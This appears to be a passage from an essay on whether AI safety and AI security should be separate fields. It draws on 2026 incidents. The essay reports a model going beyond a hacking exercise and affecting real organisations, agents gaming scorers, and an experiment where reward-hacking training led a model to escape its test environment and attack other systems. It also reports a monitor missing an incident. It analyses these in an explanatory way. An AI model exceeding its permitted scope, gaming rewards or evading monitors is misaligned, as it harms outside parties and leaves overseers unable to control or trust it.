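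A separate case is harder to blame on a faulty barrier, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. Removing access can prevent a repeat, but it doesn't explain why the model exceeded its instructions.

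Anthropic responded with both security and alignment measures. The security measures included stronger isolation for high-risk tests and a monitor that blocks attempted escapes. For alignment, it reviewed its reinforcement learning tasks. It had already stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month in the spring, and had flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could game.

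Anthropic also tested whether gameable rewards could lead to break-ins. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

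This connects a subject safety researchers had studied since 2016 to an outcome security teams exist to prevent. The connection is incomplete because the attacks were simulated and the training was worse than anything Anthropic would use for a product. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to its real incidents, but doesn't think they were the only cause. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

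The incidents weaken the idea that any institution would have had to separate the two problems. They also suggest why the separation seemed reasonable in 2019. The boat-racing agent could do nothing outside its game, and the worst a classifier could do was return a wrong label. Amodei and colleagues had warned that accidents would become more serious as systems gained direct control over things in the world. An agent that can run commands on a network can now violate security in the course of an accident.

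Institutions have changed more slowly than the systems. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still excluded failures that involve no adversary, although it had authors from two institutes with a wider remit.

### Keeping the fields apart or joining them

Researchers disagree about whether safety and security should remain separate fields. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue for a clear boundary based on intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks, and put misaligned objectives under safety. They think the distinction would help funders, regulators and researchers match each risk with the right methods.

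They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver will notice if noise has changed the message. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new one. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Someone who confuses the two problems may use a checksum when they need a keyed code.

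The example is a good one, but when applied to the incidents of 2026 it counts against their own classification, which groups misaligned objectives with noise. OpenAI's agents were working out what the scorer would check and how to get round it, as the attacker does with the checksum. A developer who took the classification literally might choose methods designed for random errors when the system under test could search for ways past them.

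Lin and colleagues have a partial answer, because they don't want the two fields to work in isolation. They expect security breaches to cause accidents and safety flaws to give attackers an opening, and they recommend red teams that look for both. Their boundary is meant to clarify the risks and doesn't require separate departments. Developers would still have to decide whether an agent's own search for loopholes counts as intent.

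Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. This distinction works better for the attack on Hugging Face because it doesn't depend on what the agents intended. OpenAI had a safety problem, since its agents were harming someone else, and Hugging Face had a security problem, since an outsider was harming its systems.

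Qi and colleagues also ask for joint management of the two kinds of risk, but their main worry is that vague terms will cause people to forget one of them. Academics might ask for laws on "AI safety" and assume these will cover attacks, and officials who use the term more narrowly might then write laws that don't. This is a reason to name both kinds of risk in a law or contract, even if one team handles them.

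Liability law may also treat the two differently. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a company responsible if it had installed no safeguards and its model caused harm. If the company had followed good practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the user's act might break the chain of responsibility. The company would have a harder time making that argument if an agent caused the harm without any such user.

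Qi and colleagues report that other writers arrange these fields differently. Joseph Thacker, writing from the security side, treats AI safety as part of AI security, the reverse of the view in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Heidy Khlaaf separates alignment, system safety and security into three subjects. Separating alignment from system safety avoids one source of confusion, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe.

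More recently, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the US government extend an existing security practice to misaligned AI by treating models in sensitive jobs as it treats employees with access to secrets. An insider can do harm without breaking in, as when a network engineer for San Francisco used legitimate access to deny the city control over part of its own network.

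Insider risk suits misalignment better than most security concepts because it doesn't depend on malice. The US definition covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", including through carelessness or in the belief that they are doing right. But most existing rules refer to a person, so programmes based on them may not cover a model. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models under realistic conditions, monitor them continuously, and limit the harm a model can do if both testing and monitoring fail.

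Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Agencies vet a person's history and can threaten prosecution, and neither measure is easy to apply to software that runs as many copies at once. They also caution that misbehaviour in controlled tests doesn't prove that a deployed model will behave the same way. Their memo is partly advocacy, since one of them works for the AI Policy Network and the others for Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of behaviour.

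*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a catalogue of attacks, under the name "agentic insider threat". The catalogue lists the attacker's position, knowledge and goal for each threat. For this one, the position is "None (emergent from training)" and the knowledge is "N/A". Microsoft had a similar difficulty in 2019, when the columns it had designed for attackers did not apply to its table of unintentional failures. The survey at least lists misalignment alongside the attacks, so a security team working through the catalogue will come across it.

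The survey also makes the doubtful claim that no test before deployment can detect such a threat. This is true only because the survey defines the threat as a system that behaves correctly in tests and goes wrong afterwards. The agents of 2026 misbehaved during tests, so developers can catch at least some misalignment before release. But Anthropic found that its usual checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. These findings partly support the survey's recommendation that organisations keep monitoring agents after deployment.

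The insider approach is attractive mainly because security staff already know how to monitor systems and limit access. They can stop a misaligned agent from doing damage without knowing why it went wrong. But the developer still has to correct the flawed rewards, because an agency that withdraws a model's access does not change what the model learned, and a replacement trained on the same rewards may do the same thing.
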